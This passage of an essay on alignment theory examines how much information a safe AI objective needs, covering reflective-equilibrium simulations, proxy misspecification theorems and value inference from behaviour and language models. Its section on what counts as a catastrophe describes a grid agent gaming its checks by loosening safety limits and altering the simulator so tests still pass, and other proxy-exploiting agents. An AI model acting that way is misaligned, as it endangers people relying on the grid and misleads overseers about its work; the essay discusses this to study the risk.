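He does not insist on a unique end point for humanity either. Different reasonable definitions of what people would want might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He would accept any of these as long as the result was a good place to live. This makes the choice between them less important, but judging whether a place is good enough still requires some standard that the competing procedures share.

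### Why there might be few end points

A person's values have to fit together, which can rule out most conceivable results. Ann's six principles have 64 possible subsets, but only eight contain exactly one principle from each pair. If a further belief made her choice in one pair determine her choices in the others, only two subsets would remain, and she would need one bit instead of three.

Disagreement can also shrink as people correct their mistakes. Suppose two copies of Ann reflect separately, and her starting point determines the right verdict in every case. If each copy is wrong about 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 18%. If further reflection reduces their errors to 1%, they disagree about only 2%. Their early disagreement would have been poor evidence that their reflection had several end points. However, this reasoning applies only to questions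 that the starting point settles. When the copies disagree on other questions, neither has made a mistake, so more care won't necessarily make them agree.

Two sets of values that look equally good to Ann today may not look equal once she has reached one of them. If one version of her cares only about reducing suffering and the other only about preserving wilderness, each may regard the other's ideal world as a disaster. So a tie between them may not be like a tie between two equally good routes, where a traveller loses nothing by taking either. Ties might matter less where the end points agree, and Carlsmith expects most of his plausible idealised selves to agree on many things, such as that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks.

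Some people argue that we should reflect as if there were a single end point, because if there isn't one, all the results are equally acceptable and we lose nothing. This is reasonable for someone whose values are still largely unsettled, but someone with firm convictions might lose them through an arbitrary process.

### Simulated reflection

Computer simulations can send very simple agents through reflection more than once from exactly the same state, which no experiment can do with a person. Researchers have simulated a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree.

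Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe each case by five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. An agent's principle has a central case and a tolerance, and covers every case that differs from the central one in no more features than the tolerance allows. The agent considers cases one at a time. When its intuition about a case conflicts with its principle, the agent can dismiss the intuition, choose a new central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision.

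There are 2^32 ways to sort 32 cases into acceptable and unacceptable, so specifying an arbitrary sorting takes 32 bits. Apart from principles that accept everything or nothing, the model allows only 128 equilibria, and specifying one of them takes seven bits. Requiring one principle of this form to cover all the judgements therefore removes 25 of the 32 bits.

All of the agents reached an equilibrium, but the remaining seven bits still allowed them to reach different ones. It was surprisingly hard to get a group to settle on a small number of equilibria. Agents could diverge even with extensive support, such as shared intuitions, identical initial principles and similar ways of resolving conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that interaction between members probably helps real communities agree.

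They simplified the model in ways that make equilibrium easier to reach, and they argue that more realistic agents would do no better. But one of these simplifications may make agreement harder. The model's agents never reconsider a case after accepting or rejecting it, so an early accident constrains everything that follows. People who can reopen old questions might recover from such accidents.

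A different model gives more encouraging results. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium (2024)* credits it to Beisbart, Betz and Brun, who introduced it in 2021 to help people understand reflective equilibrium. In the model, an agent has access to all the sentences under discussion and the arguments that connect them. It alternately revises its theory and its commitments to improve a score. The score is higher when the theory and commitments agree, when the theory is simple and has wide scope, and when the commitments stay close to the agent's initial ones.

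One set of simulations used this model with seven sentences and randomly generated arguments, and followed every branch when revisions had equal scores. Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, a state with the best possible score in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. The other 23% led to more than one, even though the arguments and scoring rule were the same on every branch.

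Coherence also reduced the variety of results in these simulations. In a further test with 30 sets of arguments, a median of 870 different starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached a median of only 22 different equilibria. Specifying one of 870 starting points takes about 9.8 bits, and specifying one of 22 equilibria takes about 4.5. In all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. A single starting point produced this much variety in only 8 of 30,879 simulations.

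We can't infer from these figures how often human reflection has a single end point. The sentences had no moral content, and a detailed moral theory can easily involve more than a hundred claims, which creates many more opportunities for ties. The experimenter also chose the scoring rule's weights for the three goals (55%, 35% and 10%) because they helped agents reach full equilibrium. Real people don't have such exact weights. If several sets of weights fit someone's values equally well, choosing one may require bits beyond those counted in the simulations.

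### Evidence from human judgement

The order in which people consider cases affects their judgement, even among experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced their verdicts at least as much as those of other academics. Making participants pause and consider different versions of a case before answering did not reduce the effect. The pause was short, so the effect might still fade with years of reflection.

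Discussion between people doesn't reliably produce agreement either. In a deliberative poll, a sample of citizens reads balanced information about a policy question, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Christian List and colleagues compared participants' rankings of the options before and after several such polls. Afterwards, the rankings fitted better on a single scale, such as one from the least to the most government spending, but participants did not generally become more likely to agree about which option was best. This shows that people can come to understand a question in the same way and still answer it differently. It is weak evidence about the end points of one person's reflection, because the participants started with different values and had little time.

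### Why reflection can be worthwhile without converging

Someone who expects reflection to have several possible end points may still have good reason to reflect. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to benefit from refining its values before it acts.

On this view, an option is often a bundle of more specific options that the agent hasn't yet told apart. Suppose Ann plans to spend Saturday helping a charity, which she values at 10. She could serve meals or do the accounts, but she has never thought about the difference. She expects that after reflection she will value one of these at 14 and the other at 6, though she doesn't know which. Her expected value is 10 if she does whichever job comes along, but if she reflects first, she can choose the job she values at 14.

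The theorem requires that Ann's current value for an option equal the average value she expects to give it after reflection. She must be uncertain about what she will find, so that the two versions are almost sure to differ in value. The option she refines must be one of her current favourites, and reflection must not use up anything she values. If these conditions hold, the expected value of her best option is strictly higher after reflection than before.

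London and Mohseni show that when reflection uses time or other resources, an agent should continue as long as the next refinement is worth more than the resources it uses, provided that the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero. If successive refinements would add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units of value and each uses resources worth 0.8, Ann should stop after the third. She can therefore be right to stop long before any ideal end point, and how soon she should stop depends partly on how busy she is.

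Refinement can also remove some of the conflicts that create multiple end points. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad. Honesty favours telling him, compassion favours staying silent, and she doesn't know how to weigh them. On reflection, she may find a way to tell him that is both more honest and kinder than anything she had considered, including silence. She can then act without deciding which value matters more. If all the conflicts between two of her principles disappeared in this way, she would have four possible end points instead of eight and would need only two further bits. London and Mohseni prove that such a solution has some chance of appearing if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, but they don't claim that it always will.

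Their main theorem does not imply that reflection converges, because it treats the result of refinement as a random draw from the possibilities that the agent expects. Two copies of Ann could draw different results. One might come to value serving meals at 14 and doing the accounts at 6, while the other comes to value them the other way round. Each has gained four units by her own new standard, as the theorem predicts, but they now disagree about how to spend Saturday. If Ann's existing values determined which job she would prefer, careful copies would get the same answer. The theorem holds whether or not her values determine this, so we can't use it to find out whether they do.

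The theorem also doesn't apply to some of the changes that worried Carlsmith. An altruist who knows that a novel will turn her into an egoist expects to value helping strangers less after reading it than she does now, which violates the theorem's first condition. Whether she should read the novel therefore depends on whether she regards the change as a discovery or as damage.

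## How many bits a safe objective needs

Reflection may leave a few bits of a person's values unsettled, and a designer who tries to write those values into an AI will probably leave out more. The harm this does depends on how a powerful agent behaves when its specification is almost right. Yudkowsky thinks the harm could be total, a claim he calls the fragility of value. Arbital illustrates it with an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might create none of the possible value, rather than 95% of it. For example, the 950 bytes might cover everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it.

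Fragility would also make values hard to learn from examples. Every example of a good life would presumably involve someone conscious, so a learner could not tell from the examples whether a good life requires consciousness.

The illustration shows that some omissions could be disastrous, but others might hardly matter. If the missing 50 bytes ranked ice cream flavours, the AI would probably still do well. The harm also depends on how much the agent can choose which situations it faces. In the earlier world of 1,000 kinds of situation, an agent whose rule is right about 97% of them may go wrong far more than 3% of the time if it can seek out the exceptions.

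### Small errors with large costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical model of this problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy reward, the objective it optimises, mentions only some of them. In the paper's example, a website ranks content for its users, and the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each attribute has a score, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100.

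Suppose that no score can fall below zero and that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two scores at 7, for a total of 16. A robot that maximizes only revenue and engagement will shift resources towards them. It may pass through the best possible total of 20, with all four scores at 5, but it will end with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.

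Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. The main conditions are that the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if pushed far enough in any direction, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. The theorem is about missing attributes rather than missing bits. Since a short phrase might be enough to name the missing attribute, a specification could be nearly complete in bits and still lead to disaster.

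A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies proxies that reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that paper's example, in which an agent moves between three states. The agent waits in a common state, which has a reward of 0, until it gets a chance to move to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. From there it can reach a valuable goal, and it then returns to the common state.

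Two proxy errors of almost the same size can have completely different effects. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step, and the goal is worth 1,000. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 999 units, or about 9.8 per step. If the proxy assigns the stepping stone a value of 50 instead of −1, staying there forever earns 50 per step in proxy reward, compared with about 10 for completing the circuit. The agent therefore stays and loses one unit of true reward per step, the worst possible result. If the proxy instead values the stepping stone correctly but undervalues the goal by 50, the agent still behaves perfectly.

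Something similar happened with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which players have to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained an agent on people's choices between short clips of play, and the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. People had probably preferred clips in which the character got closer to the key, and the learning method treated getting closer as valuable in itself.

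### A designer's message to a capable agent

These examples show that small errors can be harmful, but not how much information is needed to avoid them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on that amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a designer, an agent and a set of possible outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the full record of what the agent will observe, including requests, data and test results. A policy is a way of responding to those observations.

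The true reward function r\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, according to the designer's preferences. The designer can't write r\* down exactly, so they send a message of k bits, from which the agent builds a proxy reward r̂. The message includes everything that conveys the designer's preferences, such as code, people's ratings of the agent's behaviour or written principles. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

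The message must be at least as long as the mutual information between r\* and r̂, in Shannon's sense. A message of k bits can take at most 2^k forms, so it has an entropy of at most k bits. The proxy depends on r\* only through the message, and processing a message can't add information about r\*. Therefore

k ≥ I(r\*; r̂).

The average length can be slightly smaller if the designer may send messages of different lengths. If the mutual information is 4 million bits, this saves at most about 23 bits.

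### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over. They call the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy the contemporary value, V₀. For the grid, this is roughly the value of leaving its present managers in charge.

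In the other kind of ignorance, an agent understands the world perfectly but pursues an uninformed reward function. For example, a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange everything to achieve it. The expected true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function is the primordial value, V̄, and the standard deviation of that reward is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is at least zero and have in mind situations where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is much higher, because a competent agent with a random goal does more damage than a random policy.

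They then choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call an expected performance below V† catastrophic. Expected performance is an average, so an agent could meet a threshold of 0.5 by producing a worthless outcome half the time and an outcome worth 1 the other half, which most people would not call safe.

An agent running a power grid could cause a catastrophe if it were rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent could reduce them by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that the software still passed its tests. This would create a serious risk of a huge blackout. The designer could forbid this trick after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

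### The lower bound

Their main theorem states that if the agent's expected performance reaches V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, b), where b = V̄ + σ̄/2.

The attainability p is the greatest chance that a capable agent has of producing any one specific outcome. To calculate it, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the world could bring about each outcome, average over the possible worlds, and choose the outcome with the largest average. The function d is the relative entropy of two probabilities,

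d(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

and it gives the least information needed to raise a chance of success from b to a. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and b = 0.001, the first term is 0.5 × log 500, or about 4.5 bits, and the second is about −0.5. So d is about 4 bits, and the minimum message depends on p as follows.

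| Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits (0.5 gigabytes) |

The last figure is somewhat smaller than an uncompressed human genome. Greater caution increases these amounts by less than one might expect. A threshold of 0.99 raises d to about 9.8 bits, so the minimum at one in a million becomes about 10 million bits. (The theorem allows this threshold only if V₀ is at least as high.)

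b could be 0.001 if one outcome in 250,000 were worth 1 and all the others were worth nothing, since σ̄ would then be 0.002. Marklund and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the theorem, in which b is the average reward with negative rewards counted as zero. In this example that average is 0.000004, which raises d to about 8 bits and doubles the figures in the table.

### Why a safe message has to cover so many cases

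Marklund and colleagues also prove a simple special case, which this story illustrates. A traveller will land on one of 1,000 islands, each with its own endless variety of plants. One plant in 1,000 is safe to eat, and the traveller can't tell which. A botanist who knows every plant must write instructions before anyone knows where the traveller will land. On arrival, the traveller will eat whichever local plant the instructions rank highest.

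Without instructions, the traveller has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a safe plant. Raising this to one half takes at least 4 bits for a single island. Knowing about the plants on one island doesn't help with another, so the total for all the islands is at least 4,000 bits. The botanist could give better instructions for some islands than for others, but that can't bring the total below 4,000, because raising the chance of success takes more bits the higher it already is. A straightforward message would name the first safe plant on 500 of the islands. Each name takes about 11 bits, so the message comes to about 5,700 bits, not far above the minimum.

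Each island corresponds to a set of outcomes that might turn out to be attainable, and p is one in 1,000 because each plant grows on only one island. The designer has to prepare a long contingency plan because the message comes before the agent learns about the world. If the agent could reliably produce some safe outcome whatever the world was like, the designer would only have to identify that outcome.

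The story also bears on the claim that value is fragile. Suppose p is one in a million and the designer sends only 95% of the 4 million bits. The theorem permits an expected performance of about 0.48 instead of 0.50. With half the bits, it permits about 0.29. So the best achievable average falls gradually as the message gets shorter. But the result for any one traveller may be all or nothing, since a traveller who lands on an island that the instructions omit will probably eat poison. In this model, then, a small gap in a well-designed message raises the chance of disaster only slightly. Yudkowsky's example concerns a gap that affects every case, such as leaving out consciousness. A message is vulnerable to such gaps if it states its most general requirements only once.

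### Half a megabyte or a million terabytes

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need to include millions or billions of outcomes. The total would be millions or billions of terabytes. With p at one in a million in both calculations, a million terabytes is 2 trillion times the half megabyte above.

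The difference comes entirely from d. A full record of one outcome could take up a terabyte, but the designer only needs to identify an outcome that is safe. If one in 1,000 is safe, that takes about ten bits, however long each record is. Marklund and colleagues explain that d scales with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which depends on how rare such outcomes are.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a small b, d is roughly ½ log₂(1/b) − 1. Reducing b from one in 1,000 to one in a million therefore raises d only from 4 bits to 9. For d to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion), which is a decimal point followed by almost 5 trillion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

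Safe outcomes are arguably this rare. Nearly all possible terabyte records are random noise, while the record of a well-run grid would have clear patterns. If every record of normal operation can be compressed to half its length, such records make up at most about one in 2^(4 trillion) of all possible records. But the same patterns make these records easy to describe as a group, since an ordinary compression program can tell them apart from noise. The theorem rules out this shortcut by assuming that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. The terabytes are therefore necessary only if safe outcomes are both astronomically rare and patternless.

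The assumption that rewards are unrelated also makes a proof possible despite Chaitin's theorem. Someone who thinks a short principle generates the target will reject that assumption.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

Human preferences have patterns. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will probably dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which they divide the outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the greatest expected attainability of any group.

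They argue that grouping might not help much. In their special case, the world is deterministic, and whenever one outcome in a group is attainable, so are all the others. A group is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so if p was one in a million, the bound stays at 4 million bits.

Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one world in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then produce at least one of them in about 63% of worlds, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6.

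Ordinary cases seem closer to the second assumption. The coding agent can almost never produce one exact record, because the record depends on the weather and on what people ask for. But the outcomes in which the grid keeps running normally include records for every kind of weather, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them. If this is right, the attainability of the best group should be high.

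However, the second theorem assumes that the agent already knows how to sort outcomes into groups, and the bound does not include the information this takes. An agent that doesn't know what it means for a grid to run normally would need to be told. According to Yudkowsky, most of the length of a value specification comes from defining terms like this. So even if the bound were 6 bits, the full specification could be very long, with most of it describing the grouping. The length of the designer's message would then depend on how many of the right distinctions the agent had learned from other sources. Marklund and colleagues describe their kind of grouping as extreme and leave more realistic ones to future work.

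### Objectives outside the theorem

The theorems also require the proxy to be independent of the world once the designer's preferences are fixed, and they assume that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about those preferences. But designers are part of the world, and an agent that understood the world perfectly would presumably know how people react when their lights go out. A specification by reference lets the agent use such knowledge, so the bound doesn't apply. If the designer instead includes a scan of someone's brain in the message, any information in the scan about the designer's preferences counts towards the total.

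The theorems cover only what Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist objectives, which judge outcomes regardless of how they came about. They do not cover what Marklund and colleagues call deontological objectives, which judge the agent's actions directly, for instance by comparing them with what a person would do. Judging outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An AI that only imitates people is less likely to discover methods that no person knows.

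Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods of AI development. Applying the results to the AI systems themselves requires a further step, because developers often train an AI on the objective for a limited period and then deploy it with its weights fixed. They acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective after deployment. It might still behave as if it were, and they consider when this happens to be an open research question.

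### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The bound on message length assumes that the agent finds the very best policy according to its proxy. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises less thoroughly. It starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies and then moves towards policies with a higher proxy reward, but pays a penalty for moving far from its original random choice. The probability of each policy ends up proportional to

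e^(λ × expected proxy reward).

The number λ represents optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the policy that the proxy ranks highest.

Suppose there are a million ordinary policies. Half have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. There is also one disastrous policy with a true value of 0, to which the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 2. At λ = 0, the expected true value is 0.5. At λ = 5, it rises to almost 0.6, because the agent nearly always chooses one of the better ordinary policies and has only a 0.03% chance of choosing the disastrous one. At λ = 20, the agent chooses the disastrous policy 99.9% of the time. A proxy that is wrong about only one policy in a million can therefore ruin the result if the agent searches thoroughly.

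Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer sends, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than V₀. The only condition is that some initial policies might be better than others. Their proof uses a proxy that combines a faint copy of r\* with a lot of random noise. When λ is close to zero, increasing it raises the expected true value in proportion to how much the policies' true values vary.

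The guaranteed improvement may be tiny, and the theorem does not show how to find a suitable λ. It also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the truth, but a real designer's mistakes may all be biased in the same direction. Still, developers already use similar restraints, often by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during later training, or by stopping the training early. These restraints also limit how useful the AI can become.

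### Supplying the information later

In the island story, the botanist has to write thousands of bits because the instructions come before the voyage. If the traveller can radio the botanist after landing, the botanist only needs to identify a safe plant on that one island, which takes about 11 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, in which the agent keeps learning the designer's preferences while it works. The designer can comment on the agent's actions, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want by observing the world. The researchers leave for future work whether this would prevent catastrophe.

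Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that repeated instructions can work in their model. At each stage, the person gives the robot a proxy that includes only the attributes they currently care about most and least, relative to the resources each requires. The robot keeps everything else constant. On the website, it might first trade diversity for revenue, moving the scores from 1, 1, 7 and 7 to 5, 1, 5 and 7. It could then trade well-being for engagement and reach 5, 5, 5 and 5. After these two short instructions, the site has the best possible total.

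Keeping everything else constant is difficult in practice, because the robot has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has told it about. For a robot without this restriction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can keep improving the world by regularly changing the proxy to the attributes that matter most at the time, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. If the robot can do unlimited damage in an instant, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

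The approach also relies on people being able to answer the agent's questions. Van Roy imagines the genie asking King Midas, who has wished for everything he touches to turn to gold, "are you really sure? even food?" Midas could answer that at once. Comparing two detailed plans for running an electricity grid over the next decade would be much harder. Van Roy suggests that AI systems could help, for example by debating which plan is better while a person judges the debate.

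## How much must be added to human behaviour and to trained language models

An agent that can ask questions while it works needs a shorter message at the start. The message can be shorter still if the agent starts with information that people have already produced. People's behaviour reveals something about their values, and language models are trained on much of what people have written. The more of the target this behaviour or the model already determines, the less a designer must add.

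### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. Most assume that the person chooses well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a project will take. A program therefore has to infer both a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

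An observer who already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, would learn nothing by watching for longer. Even so, any reward function fits the policy, because some planner would turn that reward function into exactly that behaviour.

Suppose Dan can smoke or decline whenever a friend offers him a cigarette, and he always smokes. Here are four ways to split this policy.

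| Split | Reward for smoking | Reward for declining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Addicted | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward, except that it always accepts nicotine |

All four splits predict the same behaviour, but an assistant helping Dan would act differently under each. It would buy him cigarettes under the rational split and help him quit under the addicted split. Under the anti-rational split, it would keep cigarettes away from him, along with everything else he sought out, including food.

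Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that an agent that can't tell which reward function is the true one could do great harm. Whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rescue the observer. Write π for the policy. Applying the planner to the reward function gives back π, so for any pair that fits,

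K(π) ≤ K(planner, reward) + constant.

No pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three degenerate splits (rational, anti-rational and indifferent) come close to this minimum. For the rational split, a short program takes π, writes a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action π picks and 0 to everything else, and adds the planner that picks the higher reward. The anti-rational split needs only two minus signs more. The indifferent split puts π into the planner and sets every reward to zero. So for each of them,

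K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + constant.

The split that most people would call reasonable must also specify which parts of the behaviour were mistakes. This adds roughly K(planner, reward | π) bits, the number still needed to specify the planner and reward when the behaviour π is fully known. Suppose Dan has 1,000 habits, each of which either expresses a value or is a mistake, with no pattern determining which. The reasonable split then takes about 1,000 bits more than the degenerate ones. An observer who halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length would consider the reasonable split about 2^1,000 times less likely than a degenerate one.

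Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable split is longer, but they can't prove it. One of their arguments is that human biases involve a great deal of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete split would have to include the strength of this bias for each product and each person. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about it after hearing an argument. A reasonable split would therefore contain information about whoever made it. They also point out that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for it, though like other failed searches for short descriptions, this is weak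 evidence that none exists.

Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and reverse the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by at most a constant. So even if the reasonable split were among the shortest, a preference for simplicity would hardly distinguish what Dan wants from its opposite.

The constant could still matter, since an observer who counted the minus signs as ten extra bits would favour the unreversed split by about 1,000 to 1. But that advantage would come from the programming language, and another language could favour the reversed split just as strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language that describes the reasonable split in one character, but the missing information would then be in the language.

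### Assumptions that could identify the split

People often judge that a friend is acting against his own interests, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

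If Dan says that he wishes he could stop smoking, that doesn't settle the question, because speaking is also behaviour and the theorem covers it. A rational split can give Dan one reward for smoking and another for saying that he wants to quit. His words are evidence that he doesn't value smoking only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their values. Even then, we would have to choose which of his statements to trust, because people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

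An assumption of this kind could take only a sentence or two, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a program to infer the rest from data. This hope is in tension with their argument that the reasonable split contains a great deal of extra information. If a 500-bit rule were enough to derive the split from the policy, K(planner, reward | π) would be at most about 500 bits. Both claims could still be true in a weaker form, because a person can easily write down 500 bits that an observer relying on simplicity alone would never choose to add.

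Observing more than behaviour might also help. A brain scan could show that Dan weighs options before acting, which would count against the indifferent planner. But the observer would still need a rule for reading his values from the scan.

### Inferring values from other values

An observer who correctly interpreted everything Dan has ever done would still miss many of his values, because he never had occasion to act on them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, Dan has never done anything to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He is sure that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either.

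He can infer this because most values serve other values. A scorpion threatens a person's health, and nearly everyone wants to be healthy. He expresses the idea in a formula in which the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes.

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on another outcome is how much o changes that outcome's expected value, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and doesn't care about injections in themselves. She thinks a vaccine would reduce her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her.

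An ordinary reward-learning program that observed Miriam getting vaccinated might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. It could not infer from this that she also wants people with flu to stay at home. A program that represented her reasons could make that inference, and could also predict her attitude to a disease that doesn't exist yet.

This structure can shorten a specification considerably. If Miriam has ten basic values and 1,000 others that follow from them, someone who knows her beliefs needs only the basic ten and the formula. De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. That seems too strong, because Frankena's list of eighteen goods already leaves out things people want only as means, and de Font-Reaulx's argument doesn't shorten that list.

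The inferences also rely on normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann require. They depend on Miriam pursuing her values fairly rationally, because an anti-rational Miriam would get vaccinated if she wanted the flu. They also don't settle whether an AI should follow values that rest on false beliefs, as in De Font-Reaulx's example of a person who values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

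He doubted that statistical methods could predict attitudes to unprecedented outcomes, because there would be no earlier cases to generalise from. Language models weaken this objection. They are statistical, but they learn from text that includes people's reasons as well as their choices, and they can easily answer the question about the scorpion.

### Description length given a trained model

A developer who builds an AI from a language model starts with a network pre-trained to predict an enormous amount of text. The amount of information the developer must add is therefore the conditional description length K(target | model), the length of the shortest description of the target given the model. The model supplies facts, and it may also contain information about values.

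A trained language model has room for a specification of one person's values. A model with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, takes up 112 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, several times the tens of billions of bits that biology seems to allow for those values. This doesn't show that the model contains the specification, or that a short program could extract it.

In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Dearnaley imagines human explorers finding a planet whose intelligent species has wiped itself out, leaving behind its libraries and a copy of its internet. The explorers can grow new members of the species in artificial wombs, but have to raise the children themselves. Their instincts about children would constantly mislead them, but they could train a language model on the surviving texts and ask it how alien parents would judge a plan, or what an alien child would complain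 about.

Dearnaley gives a less than 10% chance of disaster on the first attempt, such as poisoning the children through a nutritional mistake. He thinks the explorers would probably soon do better than abusive alien parents. Their instructions could be short because the library would supply nearly everything else and the children, once they learned to talk, could correct the explorers. The example sets a low standard for success, and it assumes the explorers want to follow the model's advice.

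### Three tasks and a 151-kilobyte program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues have put upper bounds on conditional description length for three tasks: solving school mathematics problems, translating English into French, and following instructions when a computer can check the result. They used three models with published weights, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion).

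Their shortest programs contained a prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Longer ones contained training examples, which the program used to train the model further before answering. The longest contained new weights to attach to the model. They compressed the prompts and training examples using the model's own predictions, so text the model already predicted well added very little to a program's length.

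Without help, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the larger Olmo3 to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph from a standard image-recognition dataset) raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a scale that compares its output with human translations.

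Raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not score substantially higher. If the same is true of values, a model might need only a page of text to give mostly acceptable verdicts but far more to give nearly perfect ones.

These figures do not measure K(target | model), because none of the tasks was about values. The mathematics problems had an answer key and the instructions had requirements that a computer could check, but there is no comparable key for right action. A researcher could score a model by how often it agreed with a panel of people, but that would measure how many bits it takes to imitate the panel. An average score would also hide rare mistakes that a powerful agent might seek out.

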